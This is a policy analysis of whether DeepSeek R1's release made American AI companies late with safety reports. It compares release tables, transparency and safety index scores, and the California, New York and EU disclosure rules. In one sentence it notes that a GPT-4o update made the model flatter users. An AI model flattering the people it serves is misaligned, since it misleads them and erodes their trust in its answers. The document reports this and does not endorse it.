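The advice includes no count of the missing staff, and there is little evidence that the departures delayed any report. Sutskever and Leike's team did long-term research, while the preparedness team ran the tests before launches. Sutskever and Leike left just after the hurried release of GPT-4o, so their departure cannot have caused that haste. Leike said when he left that safety had taken second place to products, which suggests that haste drove some staff away.

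Staff departures could explain, at most, the lapses at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### No legal duty to publish

In spring 2025 no American law required any of these companies to publish a safety report, and their own promises were vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured this vagueness in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by scoring the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

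Low scores against such standards are unsurprising in a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much higher scores were already achievable. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The scores are based on written promises and don't show whether companies kept them.

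The lack of a law explains why a company could omit a report with few consequences. It cannot explain a change after R1, because no such law existed in 2023 or 2024 either. It also cannot explain why Anthropic published on time and xAI did not. If the lack of a law mattered a great deal, though, companies should have published reports more punctually once laws required them.

### Documentation delays before and after R1

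The table lists the main American releases from GPT-4o to Claude 4. The delay is the number of days from first public access to the first safety report.

| Release | Date | Days before or after R1 | Documentation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 252 before | 87 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 214 before | 0 days |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 181 before | 0 days |
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | 160 before | No report |
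| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 before | 0 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 before | 0 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 11 December 2024 | 40 before | No report after 113 days |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 11 after | 0 days |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 13 after | 23 days |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 28 after | No report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 35 after | 0 days |
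| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 38 after | 0 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 March 2025 | 64 after | 22 days |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 75 after | 0 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 84 after | No report |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 86 after | 0 days |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 95 after | No report |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 122 after | 0 days |

The Deep Research row, for example, means that OpenAI launched the product 13 days after R1's release and published its system card 23 days later, 36 days after R1's release.

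The share of releases with a late or missing report barely changed after R1 appeared. It was three of seven (43%) before R1 and five of eleven (45%) afterwards. The GPT-4o update arguably does not belong in this comparison, because the table leaves out earlier updates of that kind. Without it, the later figure is four of ten (40%).

The result depends on where the comparison starts. Starting with GPT-4o, which was itself a lapse, makes the period before R1 look worse. If the count starts with the next release, the lapse rate before R1 is two in six, or 33%. If it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, the rate falls to three in fourteen, or 21%, because the first seven of those releases all had a report on time. With that starting point, lapses look about twice as common after R1 as before it.

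Even that difference could easily be chance. There were seven lapses across the 24 releases, fourteen earlier and ten later. If the lapses had fallen at random, four or more would have landed in the last ten releases about 30% of the time. The longer record also suggests that practice got worse with GPT-4o in May 2024, eight months before R1.

Average delays are misleading here because they leave out reports that were never published. Among the published reports in the table, the average delay fell from about 17 days before R1 to 6 days afterwards, but a company can improve this average by not publishing a report at all.

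In the table, lapses did not become rarer as the alarm over R1 passed. In the first two months after R1, two of five releases had a late or missing report. In the next two months, two of four did, or three of five counting the GPT-4o update. If the alarm's effect had worn off quickly, lapses would have been rarer in the second period.

### Llama 4 and the companies most exposed to DeepSeek

Meta had at least as much reason as OpenAI to fear DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's R1 competed directly with Meta's Llama models, which people could also download, modify and run themselves. If R1 was the main cause of the lapses, Meta should have been among the worst offenders.

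Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 with a model card, so there was no documentation delay. According to Mamirov and colleagues, the card emphasises energy use, model compression methods, safeguards, fine-tuning and critical risks. It gives little detail on those risks. Meta says it ran expert-designed tests on chemical and biological weapons and concludes that the models would not enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it gives no scores in either area.

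Meta published a long research paper with Llama 3.1 that included trials of how much the model helped people plan attacks. It published no such paper with Llama 4, less than nine months later. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Meta among four companies that lacked basic documentation on severe risks. They found meaningful tests for such risks only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

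The missing results matter more for Llama 4 than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anyone can train a downloaded model further and remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot take back the copies. A reader of the model card cannot tell whether Meta tested what people could do with the safeguards removed.

Other evidence points to a larger decline at the companies most exposed to DeepSeek. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. The score of Mistral, a French company that develops downloadable models like Meta, fell by 37.

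This is the best cross-company evidence for an effect of DeepSeek, but it has serious weaknesses. Wan and colleagues changed many of their questions in 2025, so some of the decline may come from a harder test. The 2024 edition appeared that May, so a company could have become more secretive well before R1. And much of the index covers training data, computing power and the use of models, which companies may withhold information about to protect their business without neglecting safety.

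The record on safety reports fits the DeepSeek explanation less well. xAI had the worst record, but there is little sign that it felt especially threatened by DeepSeek. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, while Meta published Llama 4's on time. Anthropic raised DeepSeek with the US government and still published both its cards on launch day. Llama 4's card fits the explanation only if a thin report counts as a lapse, and Meta has not said why the card was so short.

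### What independent scores add

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. They asked each for a report on its own practices and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of that fall came from adding companies such as xAI, which scored only 14.

IBM scored 95 in the same year. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company cares about it, not industry-wide pressures. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* repeats this conclusion. It reasonably explains why companies differ. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than ordinary users, so its choices also reflect its market. The differences between companies also do not explain why so many scores fell in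 the same period.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety more directly. For the July 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 33 questions about seven companies between 24 March and 24 June, when most of the lapses were recent. Six outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 questions, with seven experts and evidence up to 3 June.

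| Company | Transparency index, 2024 to 2025 | Safety index, July 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | Risk assessment grade, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+, C+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | 2.10 | 2.28 | C, C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | −6 | 1.76 | 2.01 | C−, C+ |
| Meta | −29 | 1.06 | 1.32 | D, D+ |
| xAI | First scored in 2025 | 1.23 | 0.65 | F, D− |
| DeepSeek | First scored in 2025 | 0.37 | 0.47 | F, F |

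The last column is the most relevant because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. Four of the five American companies improved, and Anthropic kept its grade. Even xAI rose from F to D− in this area, although its overall score roughly halved. The higher grade fits xAI's record, since it had published no real model card by June 2025 but had published several a year later.

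Most of the other changes are too small to mean much. One step on the scale, such as from C to C+, is about 0.3 points, and only xAI's overall score moved by more than that. The experts and questions also changed between editions. OpenAI's overall grade was C in July 2025, C+ in December and C again a year after the July grade. Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were also among the companies with the worst grades in the December edition, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025).

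Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the grades penalise open models. These objections are fair reasons to distrust the exact grades, but they matter less when comparing one company's grades a year apart. xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, which may have lowered its 2026 score.

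Scores also depend heavily on method. Mamirov and colleagues had three AI models look for public documentation on each topic and vote on how complete it was. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the transparency index. Their scheme weights safety tests, which xAI's newer model cards cover, much more heavily than training data and computing power.

### What the law now requires at release

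Since spring 2025, developers have come under three sets of disclosure rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Transparency report | Transparency report | Safety and Security Model Report |
| Recipient | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before the model goes on the market |
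| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | EU rules apply from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by including the required information in a system card.

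New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, legislators justify the disclosure duty by finding that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

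The EU's AI Act is the binding law in Europe, and companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Signatories give their report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Outsiders may therefore learn less from this report than from an American transparency report. The dates in the table come from SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

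These rules would have treated the cases of spring 2025 quite differently from one another. New York defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, except only when the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment to collect feedback, but it would have had trouble claiming that this was the main purpose of opening the model to hundreds of millions of people. If the model was large enough to be covered, Google would have owed a report on 25 March.

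The GPT-4o update would have been a harder case. A developer must report on a "substantially modified" model, but California's law has each developer describe in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, and flattery is far from the catastrophic risks the law covers. The hurried testing of o3 might not have broken these state laws either, since their reporting rules set no minimum testing time.

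### Whether reports have become punctual

From mid-July 2025, most major releases again came with a report. xAI had released Grok 4 without one on 9 July. After that, OpenAI published reports on time for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, as did Google for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and xAI for Grok Code Fast 1. This list covers only a selection of prominent releases.

The improvement began before most of the legal duties took effect. ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think appeared before the EU rules started to apply on 2 August, and all six releases came before SB 53 took effect. The companies may have been preparing for laws they expected. They had also received a lot of criticism that spring, and publishing a report on launch day was an easy way to avoid more.

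Disputes continued after the law took effect. Google published the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, a week after it had probably begun using the model in Deep Think. In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, so this dispute was about what the company had disclosed, not whether it had published anything.

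A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary. Any company would be careful about what it makes legally binding, but Anthropic's most detailed promises therefore remain outside the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will also affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

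The lateness of the spring reports is hard to explain by competition alone, because reports became punctual again while competition remained strong. OpenAI and Google were publishing them on launch day by the second half of 2025, even though Altman's "code red" memo showed that the rivalry had not eased.

The improvement does fit the idea that companies treated reports as optional, and that competition made them more willing to skip one when doing so had few consequences. Public criticism and approaching laws then made the consequences more serious. The improvement would also fit a shock from R1 that faded after about six months, but the rate of lapses did not fall in the first four months after R1, which counts against this explanation. Testing time may not have improved in the same way, since testers were still complaining about short access in July 2026.

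The table has only 18 releases, so moving one or two from one group to the other changes the result. R1, the change of government and a run of new American models all came within about two months, so comparing dates can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Internal emails and launch plans could help answer more of these questions, but the companies have published very few.
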